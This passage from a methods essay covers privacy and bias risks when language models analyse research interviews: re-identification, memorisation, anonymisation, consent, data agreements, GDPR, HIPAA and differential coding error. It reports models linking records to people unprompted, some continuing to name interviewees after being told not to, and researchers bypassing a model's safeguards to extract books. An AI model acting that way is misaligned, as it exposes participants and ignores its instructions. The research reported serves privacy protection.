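They then built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had identified themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. A model wrote an imaginary interview for each person from facts on the web pages that person had linked to. The five best model configurations correctly named 47–48% of the people. More worryingly, for six of the configurations, answers marked as high confidence were right 89–97% of the time, so a searcher could discard the doubtful names and trust most of the others.

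Averaged across the configurations, confident and correct answers identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's research topic and publications are public and distinctive, while many actors share the same credits. A bus driver with high blood pressure has probably left much less online than either, and Wen and Li warn against applying their figures to the general population. The results are most directly relevant to interviews with academics, executives, officials and other people with public careers.

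Switching off web search reduced the risk but did not remove it. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% of the 822 people from what the models had learned in training. Because people can run these models themselves, no provider can detect or block such use.

### Identification that nobody asked for

A model can also link records to a person during ordinary analysis. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of small tables, one of them anonymised, that had exactly one person in common. The user asked a routine question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Across 60 such cases, Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% and GPT-5 in 13%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

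An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero. It also lowered scores on the analysis task, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't guarantee much protection. When Wen and Li told 12 model configurations not to identify interviewees, some stopped completely, while others went on naming people in most cases. Some that withheld names had still found them during their searches.

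An agent that merges interviews with public data could show a participant's name to a research assistant who was not supposed to see it.

### Text that a model repeats

An interview that a provider uses for training could in principle reappear in a model's answer to someone else. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorisation from extractability. A model has memorised a passage if training has made that passage unusually probable. The passage is extractable if a user can get the model to produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

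Commercial models have memorised some text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of a Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced some entire books once the researchers bypassed its safeguards. But copies and quotations of a famous book appear all over the internet, whereas an interview might enter the training text only once.

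Repetition seems to make most of the difference. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into the data they used for fine-tuning, which is extra training of an existing model on a particular dataset. They then gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether it filled in the rest. In one experiment with the small model Gemma 2, they varied how often the same 50 items appeared:

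| Times each item appeared in the data | Share of items the model reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |

Other models needed more repeats, but a study that interviews the same people ten times, with each person's phone number at the top of every transcript, could still reach a dangerous number of repeats.

Noor and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. None of the four models trained this way reproduced any item, even after 50 repeats. But the models became worse at their ordinary tasks. Gemma 2's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 87% to 74%.

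Earlier reports of models leaking personal details may be exaggerated, because a model that reads "Jane Smith" and produces a plausible address for her may have guessed it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models in 32 languages on details from the models' training text. The largest model correctly completed about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers, nearly always when the prompt already contained most of the answer. Without such clues, the rate fell almost to zero.

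Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem with short passages. They took a model whose training text is public, gave it the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, and checked whether it continued them exactly for the next ten tokens (words or parts of words). It did so about 24% as often for passages it had never seen as for passages in its training text. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore just predictable wording.

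On this evidence, a model is unlikely to repeat contact details from a transcript that appeared once in its training text. The evidence is weaker for distinctive stories, which none of these experiments tested, and for the largest models, since Noor's and Luo's teams used small ones. The most practical warning is that teams that fine-tune a local model on their own interviews may share parts of those interviews if they share the model.

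### Removing or generalising details

The simplest way to anonymise transcripts is to use software that masks names, places and similar terms. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared this with more thorough methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews. They chose interviews that a model had already traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, so the results apply to the hardest cases. Three models then tried to identify the interviewees from the altered transcripts.

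Li and colleagues also measured how much each method harmed the analysis. They listed 4,758 pairings of a fact about an interviewee with something that person had said, such as being a teacher and distrusting AI grading. They then used a separate model to estimate how many of these pairings a reader could still recover.

| Method | Interviews still identified, of 53 | Pairings kept |
|---|---|---|
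| Masking names and similar terms | 26–40 | 96% |
| Asking a model once, briefly, to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier method that rewrites the text repeatedly | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the team's method, tailored to each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Replacing words with random noise, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Masking names keeps nearly everything of analytic value, but also most of the information that identifies people. The noise method protects participants completely, but only because it destroys the text. AURA, which finds the risky passages and rewrites only those, offers the best compromise in the table, though it still loses about a quarter of the pairings.

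The information lost is mainly about people's backgrounds. When a version of AURA hid a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, a reader could still recover 95% of what interviewees had said but only 75% of the facts about them. If a researcher changes "school bus driver" to "works in transport", a later reader can still see that the patient was very frightened of fainting, but not why. Comparisons between groups are affected most, because they depend on these background facts.

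In the tailored versions of AURA, a model with web access first looked for the details that could identify each person. If a team used a commercial model for this step, it would protect the interview from later readers but share the original with the model's provider.

Another option is to replace true details with plausible false ones. Wen and Li tried this on 143 of their imaginary interviews, in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. The average success rate across 12 configurations fell from 75% to 34%. Masking names lowered it only to 62%, and at least one configuration still identified 85% of the interviewees. However, some models treated the false details as transcription errors and still named the right person. The false details also remain in the data, so a later researcher counting occupations would be counting invented ones.

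### Restricting access or publishing summaries

A team can limit who reads the transcripts instead of altering them. An archive can vet applicants, make them sign an agreement not to identify anyone, or let them work only on its own computers. This keeps the detail that makes interviews valuable, but it makes checking a study slower, and students, journalists and researchers without an institution may not get access at all. None of these studies tested how well such controls work. An agreement would also need to cover language models, because an approved reader who pastes a transcript into a chat website gives a copy to another company.

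Restricted access still seems the better choice for detailed interviews with people who are easy to find, since no method that Li and colleagues compared both protected the participants and kept the text intact.

Publishing summaries instead of transcripts gives readers much less to search with, but only if each summary covers many people. In the Hacker News test, the agents identified two-thirds of the users from a summary of each one. Even a table covering the whole group can expose someone if it lists only one school bus driver.

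Summaries also prevent other researchers from checking the analysis. If a language model coded the interviews, outsiders need the original passages to find out whether it mislabelled them or invented quotations. A team can reduce this problem by publishing the themes, counts and coding instructions, and keeping the transcripts in a restricted archive where a reviewer can compare a sample of the codes with the text.

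## What consent, contracts and data protection law allow

A researcher needs three permissions before giving a dataset to a language model. The participants must have agreed to the use, unless an ethics board has excused the researcher from asking them. Whoever supplied the data must allow it, usually through a data use agreement, a contract that sets what a researcher may do with the dataset. The law must also allow it. One permission doesn't replace another. Hospital records can meet the legal standard for de-identification while the contract forbids pasting them into a chat website, and a university must follow data protection law even when a patient has consented.

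### What participants agreed to

Many consent forms promise that only the research team will see the data. Suppose the 200 blood-pressure patients signed such a form in 2021, and the team now wants to send their transcripts to a language model provider.

When a consent form promises that "only the research team" will see interviews, researchers can argue that sending transcripts to a language model provider keeps the promise. They have long stored transcripts with cloud companies and sent recordings to transcription services, and few participants would call that a breach. On this view the promise is about who reads the interviews, and a provider that processes text automatically on the university's instructions is more like a storage service than a reader. The argument against is that a patient who reads "only the research team" does not picture a company in another country, whose staff may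 open the transcript if an automated check flags it.

Whether the team keeps its promise probably depends on the type of account. If the provider trains on the chats or lets reviewers read them, the team has broken its promise on either view. An account with zero data retention and no human review is much closer to ordinary cloud storage, and an ethics board could reasonably accept it. The team should still ask the board, because it has an interest in interpreting its old promise loosely. Running a local model on the university's machines avoids the problem.

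Ethics guidance tends to be stricter. The University of Surrey's *Ethics of AI in QDA*, a guide to AI in qualitative data analysis, tells researchers to be upfront with participants and seek their consent if they use generative AI for any part of the analysis. It makes no exception for local models. Davison and colleagues wanted consent for each company that receives the data. Participants may also object for reasons other than privacy. Someone who does not mind where an interview is stored may still dislike having a machine interpret their account of a parent's death.

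One objection to seeking specific consent for language models is that researchers have never sought it for particular statistical packages, and longer forms get less attention. The objection is weak for a new study, where a short paragraph in the form is enough. It is stronger for a ten-year-old study of thousands of people, many of whom have moved or died, because requiring fresh consent could rule out any new analysis.

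The Common Rule, the US federal rules on research with people, requires many consent forms to state whether the team might remove identifiers and then reuse the data or share them with other investigators without asking again. A language model provider is not another investigator, so a participant who accepted this statement has not clearly agreed to have their data sent to a provider.

For the blood-pressure study, a clearer paragraph might be:

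> We would like to use an AI model to help sort what people tell us into topics. We will remove your name from the transcript and send it to [company], which may keep it for up to [30 days]. The company has agreed not to train its models on it. Its staff would not normally read it, but they could if an automatic safety check flagged it. A court could also order the company to keep it longer. A researcher will check the results. You can say no to this and still take part.

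Naming the company lets participants look it up, but the team must then ask them again if it changes provider. The phrase "a company under contract with the university" would be more flexible but less informative.

If 30 of the 200 patients refuse to let a language model analyse their interviews and the team drops them, the findings may be biased, because people who are hiding something from an employer are probably more likely to refuse. The team could code those 30 interviews by hand, but it should then also hand-code some of the other 170. Otherwise it will not know whether a difference between the groups comes from the patients or from how their interviews were coded.

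Teams that only want to try out a model can avoid the consent problem by interviewing each other. Wachinger, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections*, gave ChatGPT a 58-minute interview that one co-author had conducted with another. They needed no ethics board approval and published the whole transcript. It was too long for a single prompt, so they split it into six parts with a free website, which was no longer accessible by early 2024. This did no harm because the transcript was public, but a team that had used the site for a patient's interview might have found nobody to ask about stored copies.

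### Data about a community

Individual consent does not address harm to a group. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration history, and the migration findings conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples. Removing names would not have prevented the harm, because the findings were about the tribe.

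Indigenous organisations have proposed rules for data about their communities. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Both treat a community as having claims over data about it, in addition to the claims of each member.

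Sending a community's interviews to a model provider fits badly with the principle of possession, because the contract is between the university and the provider and normally gives the community no power to order deletion. Running a model on the community's own machines would solve this, but the community might still reject the model's interpretation of, say, a sacred story.

One difficulty with collective authority is deciding who speaks for the community. Leaders could block a study of abuse that individual members want to join. The usual solution is to ask both the community's representatives and each participant for consent, but that doesn't help when they disagree.

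### What the dataset's owner allows

MIMIC is a family of databases containing de-identified records of patients from a Boston hospital. PhysioNet, which distributes it, requires researchers to complete training and sign an agreement. In version 1.5.0 of the agreement, each researcher promises, "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else." None of the ten clauses mentions APIs or language models, so whether a model provider counts as "anyone else" is open to interpretation.

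In two notices, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) and *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet interprets sending MIMIC data through an API or using them on an online platform as prohibited sharing. Both notices make exceptions for some online services, but on different terms.

| | Notice of April 2023 | Notice of September 2025 |
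|---|---|---|
| Services suggested | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini through Google's Vertex AI, Claude | None |
| Local models | Not mentioned | Strongly recommended |
| Storage by the provider | No general rule | Forbidden |
| Training on the data | Presented as excluded for Bedrock, Gemini and Claude | Researcher must verify that there is none |
| Human review | Researcher must opt out on Azure | Researcher must verify that there is none |

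The earlier notice is dated 18 April 2023 but mentions Gemini, which Google released that December, so PhysioNet must have edited it later. A team that relied on the notice should keep a copy of the version it read.

The later notice requires more than zero data retention. PhysioNet warns that a service advertising zero retention may still fall short because of internal processing, logging or caching, such as OpenAI's 24-hour cache. It also tells researchers not to use a service if they cannot fully verify its practices. Taken literally, this excludes almost every commercial provider, because outsiders cannot inspect a provider's systems. PhysioNet presumably accepts written terms as verification, since it explains which settings to check, but the researcher bears the risk of being wrong about a provider's practices.

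A team can now commit a breach by using the services named in 2023. If it switched from an older Claude model on Bedrock to Claude Fable 5.2, it would be storing MIMIC data with a third party under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models, unless it had a temporary exemption.

Two other clauses matter more now than when PhysioNet wrote them. The first has researchers promise not to attempt to identify anyone, but models sometimes link records to people without being asked, and it is unclear whether the researcher has then "attempted" to identify them. Running the agent without web access is the sensible precaution. The second requires researchers who openly publish results to put their code in an open repository. Prompts are arguably part of the code and often include sample records to show the model what to do, so a careless upload could publish patients' notes.

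The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives researchers controlled-access data, such as people's genomes, only after approving a request that names who will use them. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that entering such data into a public generative AI tool violates the data use agreement. NIH's rule depends mainly on who receives the data, whereas PhysioNet's depends on what the provider does with them. Under NIH's rule, a company's promise not to store the data would not by itself be enough if the approved request doesn't name the company.

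NIH also applies its rules to models trained on the data, and counts a generative model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may develop such a model if NIH has approved the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must give it up when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project instead. These limits make it harder for others to check or reuse the work, but they are a reasonable precaution because fine-tuned models can reproduce text that appeared repeatedly in their training data.

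NIH described these limits as temporary. In May 2025 it issued a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), asking how to prevent leaks without blocking useful tools. That December NIH (2025) proposed a single policy for controlled-access data and invited comments until March 2026.

### Roles and duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The United Kingdom has its own version.

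The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles them on the controller's behalf. A university that interviews patients and chooses how to analyse the transcripts is normally the controller. It must have a contract with any processor, requiring the processor to act only on the university's documented instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return them when the service ends.

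Providers usually act as processors under their business contracts. A researcher's personal account isn't covered by such a contract with the university, and a provider that trains on the chats is a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose. If those chats contain patients' data, the university has disclosed the data to another organisation for that organisation's benefit, and would need a separate legal justification, which it would rarely have. Even under a business contract, a provider that keeps flagged conversations for two years to enforce its own usage policy is arguably acting partly for itself, which makes its role hard to classify.

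The GDPR prohibits using special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers scientific research under EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards. Many universities rely on the research exception and use the consent form to meet ethical rather than data protection requirements. In that case a patient's consent to AI analysis may not be what makes it lawful, but the university must still tell patients what happens to their data.

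Interviews often contain special categories of personal data that nobody planned to collect. A participant in a study of commuting can mention their cancer treatment or the mosque they attend, so a team should check the answers for such data as well as the questions.

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. In 2023 the European Commission accepted the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers to US companies that join it. For other transfers, universities can use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, together with an assessment of the foreign country's law. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of government surveillance, so a project lasting several years should not rely on the framework alone. Storing the data in Europe avoids a transfer only if the provider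 also processes them there and does not access them from abroad.

Some provisions make research easier. A university may reuse data for scientific research even if it collected them for another purpose, and may keep them longer than usual, as long as it applies safeguards such as replacing names with codes. If it obtained the data from someone else, it does not always have to contact people individually about a new use when doing so would take disproportionate effort. These provisions do not remove the need for a processor contract or a lawful transfer.

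The definition of research is also under discussion. In April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), and it took comments until June. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026), the draft lists six factors for judging whether work is scientific, including a methodical approach and ethical standards, and covers companies as well as universities. A model provider could in principle rely on the research provisions for its own studies of users' chats, if those studies qualified as scientific.

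### When coded data stop being personal

Researchers often replace names with codes and keep the key in a separate file. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Their university can still identify everyone, so for it the data remain personal. It was less clear whether they were also personal for a company that receives the coded text without the key.

The Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025, in a case about the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-character code. Deloitte had no access to the names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor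 (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

The press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The Single Resolution Board therefore had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

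The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. So if a university team in an EU country plans to send coded interviews to a provider, it must tell participants about the recipient when it collects the data, even if the provider will be unable to recognise anyone.

It is harder to say whether the transcripts are personal data for the provider. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, finds two conditions in the judgment for treating them as anonymous. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures, and the measures must actually prevent identification, including by cross-checking with other information. On this reading, the party claiming anonymity seems to need to show that re-identification is not a reasonable possibility.

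For most detailed interviews, the university should assume that the data remain personal, even if the provider has no key, its contract forbids identification and its staff do not normally read the text. The Court accepts that a means of identification does not count if the real risk is insignificant, but interviews are much more revealing than the material Deloitte received. The SRB's staff had filtered, grouped and generalised that material until Deloitte could not tell whether one person or several had made a comment. The school bus driver's transcript contains her work history and her town, and a provider has models that can search the web.

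The university may not be able to use the argument if the provider is its processor. The EDPS had said that Deloitte was a processor, and so the Court should not separate Deloitte's position from the SRB's. The Court did not decide the point, because it could settle the appeal without doing so. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the UK's data protection regulator does not allow organisations to judge a processor separately from the controller it works for.

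Showing that data are anonymous for the recipient would mainly simplify international transfers. Stalla-Bourdillon reasons that no restricted transfer would then take place, although the data would remain personal for the sender. The sender would probably still need a contract controlling access and use, because those controls are part of what makes the data anonymous.

EU politicians are now negotiating over the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU laws. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that under the proposal data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the privacy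 professionals' association IAPP.

National governments in the Council of the EU have rejected the new definition of personal data but accepted part of the idea behind it. A compromise text of 3 September 2026 kept the general definition but added that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition, clarifies pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, and adds targeted exemptions for scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing GDPR still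 applies.

Regulators are moving in the same direction as the Court. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October 2026, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another (Chatzitheodorou, 2026, *It's all 'relative'*). If the final guidelines keep this approach, lawyers will argue less about the definition of personal data and more about whether a particular provider could identify people from the data.

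### HIPAA in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient information for them. In the blood-pressure study, it covers the clinic notes while the clinic holds them. It probably does not cover interviews conducted by a sociology department, even when patients describe the same illness.

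A clinic may give identifiable notes to researchers if the patients sign an authorisation, or if an ethics board or privacy board waives that requirement. If the clinic or its staff want to process the notes with a provider's model, the clinic needs a business associate agreement with the provider. This contract limits how the provider may use the information and requires it to protect the data, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the data at the end. Providers generally offer such agreements only for certain business products. The provider may still store data under an agreement, so the clinic has to check the retention terms separately.

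HIPAA stops applying once the clinic has de-identified the notes. One way is for an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small. The more common way is to remove 18 types of identifier:

| Kind of information | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| Contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Place and time | Areas smaller than a state, with an exception for the first three postcode digits of populous areas; dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 |
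| Official and account numbers | Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers |
| Objects | Vehicle identifiers, including number plates; device identifiers and serial numbers |
| Online traces | Web addresses; internet protocol (IP) addresses |
| The body | Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints; full-face photographs |
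| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

The school bus driver's town and county would have to go, but her current job and her past as a nurse could probably stay. In an invented state with six million adults, using the same proportions as before, the number of people who match both details is

$$6{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{60} = 100$$

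A stranger would therefore have about a hundred candidates, which protects her much better than the original transcript did, but her employer would still recognise her as the driver who fainted.

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. US government guidance does not count a general awareness of re-identification techniques as actual knowledge, so a clinic can meet the HIPAA standard even if its staff know that language models have identified people from similar text. This makes the list a poor measure of risk for long narratives.

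### Testing one dataset

Suppose a US university team wants to use Claude Fable 5.2, through Anthropic's API, to read the discharge notes in MIMIC and find out why patients stopped taking blood-pressure medicine.

The hospital's ethics board waived patient consent when it approved the creation and sharing of MIMIC. The waiver allows research by people who accept the conditions of access. It does not show that patients would be content for a company to receive their notes, so the team should describe its planned use of a model provider to its own ethics board.

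The law is the easiest of the three for this team. The hospital removed the HIPAA identifiers and shifted the dates before releasing the records, so the team does not need a business associate agreement. A Dutch team would have to consider whether the free-text notes are still personal data under the GDPR, since meeting the American standard does not necessarily make them anonymous.

The contract rules out the plan because Anthropic would normally store the notes for 30 days, and PhysioNet forbids any storage by the provider. Using an OpenAI model with zero data retention might be acceptable if the team avoids uploaded files and batch jobs and has resolved any concerns about caching and human review. A ChatGPT Plus account would not be acceptable even with training switched off, because OpenAI would still store the conversation.

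Running a local model on a secure university server is the easiest way to meet all three requirements. PhysioNet's two notices do not address trained models, but if the team fine-tunes the model on the notes, it should keep the resulting model files as private as the notes.

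## How a model's errors become bias against groups

A team that has consent, a suitable contract and a private server can still publish a false finding about the people it studied if the model makes more mistakes about some of them than about others.

In everyday speech, "bias" means prejudice, which a language model can absorb from its training text, but in statistics it means error that does not average out, however many people a study includes. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), a study of interviews with refugees, uses the statistical meaning and counts a model as biased if its errors "are not random with respect to the characteristics of the interview subjects". Statisticians call error differential when its rate differs between the groups that a study compares.

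### From prejudice to unequal errors

A patient in the blood-pressure study might say, "They ain't never told me nothing about no side effects." In African American English, several negatives in one clause express a single negation, so the sentence is no angrier than "They never told me anything about side effects." But if the model's training text links this grammar with anger, the model is more likely to label the sentence "angry."

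A model's prejudice against a way of speaking makes little difference when a patient is clearly furious or clearly calm, but it can change the label in borderline passages. Over thousands of passages, the prejudice becomes differential error, because the model will wrongly label more people "angry" in the group that speaks this way.

A model can also make more mistakes about a group because its training text contains too little of the group's language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that writing in African American, Chicano and other non-standard varieties of English is probably scarce in training text. Stereotypes tend to cause false positives, while unfamiliarity with a group's language causes false negatives, and both can affect the same group.

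The extra training that developers use to make models behave well may cause errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examined how language models label texts for social science and found that different choices in this training were associated with different patterns of error, but it could not establish that the training caused them. In the worst cases, the models misjudged how common a category was by 20 to 40 percentage points, even though coarse measures of accuracy still looked acceptable.

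Errors can differ between groups even when the model treats every speaker alike. Suppose a model wrongly finds a complaint about side effects in 2% of passages, whoever is speaking, and the team counts a patient as complaining if the model flags at least one passage. A patient with 10 passages then has an 18% chance of a false flag, and a patient with 30 passages has a 45% chance. If women gave longer interviews than men, the study would report that women complained more. Using the share of passages flagged instead, as Ashwin and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

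### What unequal errors do to a comparison

Write $y$ for the true code (1 if the patient blames side effects, 0 if not), $\hat{y}$ for the model's code and $e$ for the error, so that $\hat{y} = y + e$. Let $x$ be the characteristic of interest, such as belonging to group B instead of group A. A simple regression of the model's codes on $x$ then gives, in a large sample,

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat{y}, x)}{\operatorname{var}(x)} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(y, x)}{\operatorname{var}(x)} + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(e, x)}{\operatorname{var}(x)}$$

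The first term on the right is the result that perfect coding would give, and the second is the bias. When $x$ marks two groups, the bias is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 30% of each group truly blame side effects. The model finds 90% of these patients in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10% of the remaining patients in group A and 20% in group B.

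| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who blame side effects | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 270 | 270 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Estimated rate | 34% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 83% |

The average error is +4 percentage points in group A and +11 in group B, which produces a 7-point gap where none exists. The formula gives the same answer. With two groups of equal size, $\operatorname{var}(x)$ is 0.25 and $\operatorname{cov}(e, x)$ is 0.0175, and $0.0175 / 0.25 = 0.07$.

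The false finding would pass a standard significance test. The gap is about 3.2 times its standard error ($z \approx 3.2$), which chance alone would produce about once in 800 studies. Overall accuracy is 86.5%, which many researchers would accept.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. With 100 patients in each group, the same gap would have a $z$ of about 1, and the team would probably report no clear difference. With 10,000 in each group, $z$ would exceed 10, and the false finding would look certain.

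A model can get the overall rate exactly right and still misstate the difference between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model slightly overstates the rate in one group and understates it by the same amount in the other. If each error is 2 points, the errors average zero across the study, but the comparison between the groups is off by 4 points.

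Errors that occur at the same rates in both groups do less damage. Suppose the true rates were 30% and 40%, and in each group the model missed 10% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The estimates would be 34% and 42%, so the real 10-point gap would shrink to 8 points. A true gap of zero would stay at zero. Such errors may hide a real difference, but they are unlikely to create a false one.

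Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, used a simulation to show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. They invented 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the odds of an adverse reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 in log-odds. Three simulated coders then labelled the records.

One coder mislabelled 15% of the records at random, and the estimated effect fell to 0.62. A second was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the reactions among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the rest. Its codes gave an effect of 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. A third was 93.8% accurate and missed mostly reactions to the older drug, which pushed the estimate up to 1.43. The second and third coders biased the estimate in opposite directions, and the second distorted it more than the first did, although the first made more than twice as many errors.

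Yang and Wang deliberately made the errors in this simulation lopsided, so it shows what can happen but not how often. They also had eight real models re-score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, and the measured benefit was smaller with every model's scores than with the human graders' scores.

A team may instead use the model to code the explanatory variable, for example whether a patient mentions cost, and use it to predict how soon the patient stopped the medicine. Random errors then put some patients in the wrong group, which usually weakens the estimated relationship. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data on students' goals and performance. It also shows that a systematic error can leave a relationship intact. For example, if a model overrates the specificity of every student's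 goals by the same small amount, the average is wrong but the slope doesn't change. Comparisons become biased when the size of the error varies with people's characteristics.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts

Ashwin and colleagues tested for this in 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live alongside Bangladeshi hosts. Interviewers asked parents, in Bengali or Rohingya, about their hopes for their eldest child, and the team worked with machine translations into English. An average interview had about 13 questions and answers, with answers of about 14 words.

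Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews. The study used 19 of their codes, several of which need careful judgement. For instance, wanting a child to become a doctor counted as an ambition, while wanting the child to live with dignity counted as an aspiration. The sociologists also divided aspirations into religious and secular ones.

The team compared two ways of extending these codes to other interviews. In the first, they gave three language models (the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT, and two versions of Llama 2) detailed definitions and four worked examples for each code, and told them to reason before answering. In the second, which they call iQual, they trained a small program for each code on the sociologists' work. These programs learn which words and phrases go with a code in this set of interviews, and most would run on an ordinary computer.

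| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| iQual | 0.969 |
| ChatGPT | 0.909 |
| Llama 2 | 0.854 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.851 |

ChatGPT made about three times as many errors as the small programs. Its accuracy was still 0.909, but accuracy is misleading for rare categories, and most codes apply to few answers. All three models assigned most codes too often. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as often in ChatGPT's, which would have badly misled readers about what these parents want.

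The team regressed each method's errors on the characteristics of the interviewee, including refugee status, education, income and the sex of the eldest child. They found a relationship in one of the 19 codes for iQual, and strong evidence of one in many codes for the language models. Even in the code where iQual's errors showed a relationship, being a refugee shifted its error by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for ChatGPT.

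These errors changed the findings. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than their hosts did. With ChatGPT's codes, the estimated difference was reversed and no longer significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had lower educational ambitions for sons than for daughters. The sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this, and the larger sample coded with iQual gave weak evidence of the opposite. An education charity that relied on ChatGPT could have aimed its programme at the wrong families.

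The study confounds refugee status with language, because interviews in Rohingya had an extra step in which transcribers wrote them down in Bengali before the machine translation. Some of the models' errors about refugees may therefore come from meaning lost in translation rather than from what the models had learned about refugees. Even so, researchers who code translated interviews will face the same bias. The comparison also somewhat favours iQual, because its programs learned from the same sociologists whose codes served as the standard.

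The models in this version date from 2023. The journal version, which Ashwin and colleagues published online in 2025, adds Llama 3 and reaches the same overall conclusion. They suspected the limitations would persist as models improved, but even Llama 3 is now old.

### Tests on newer models

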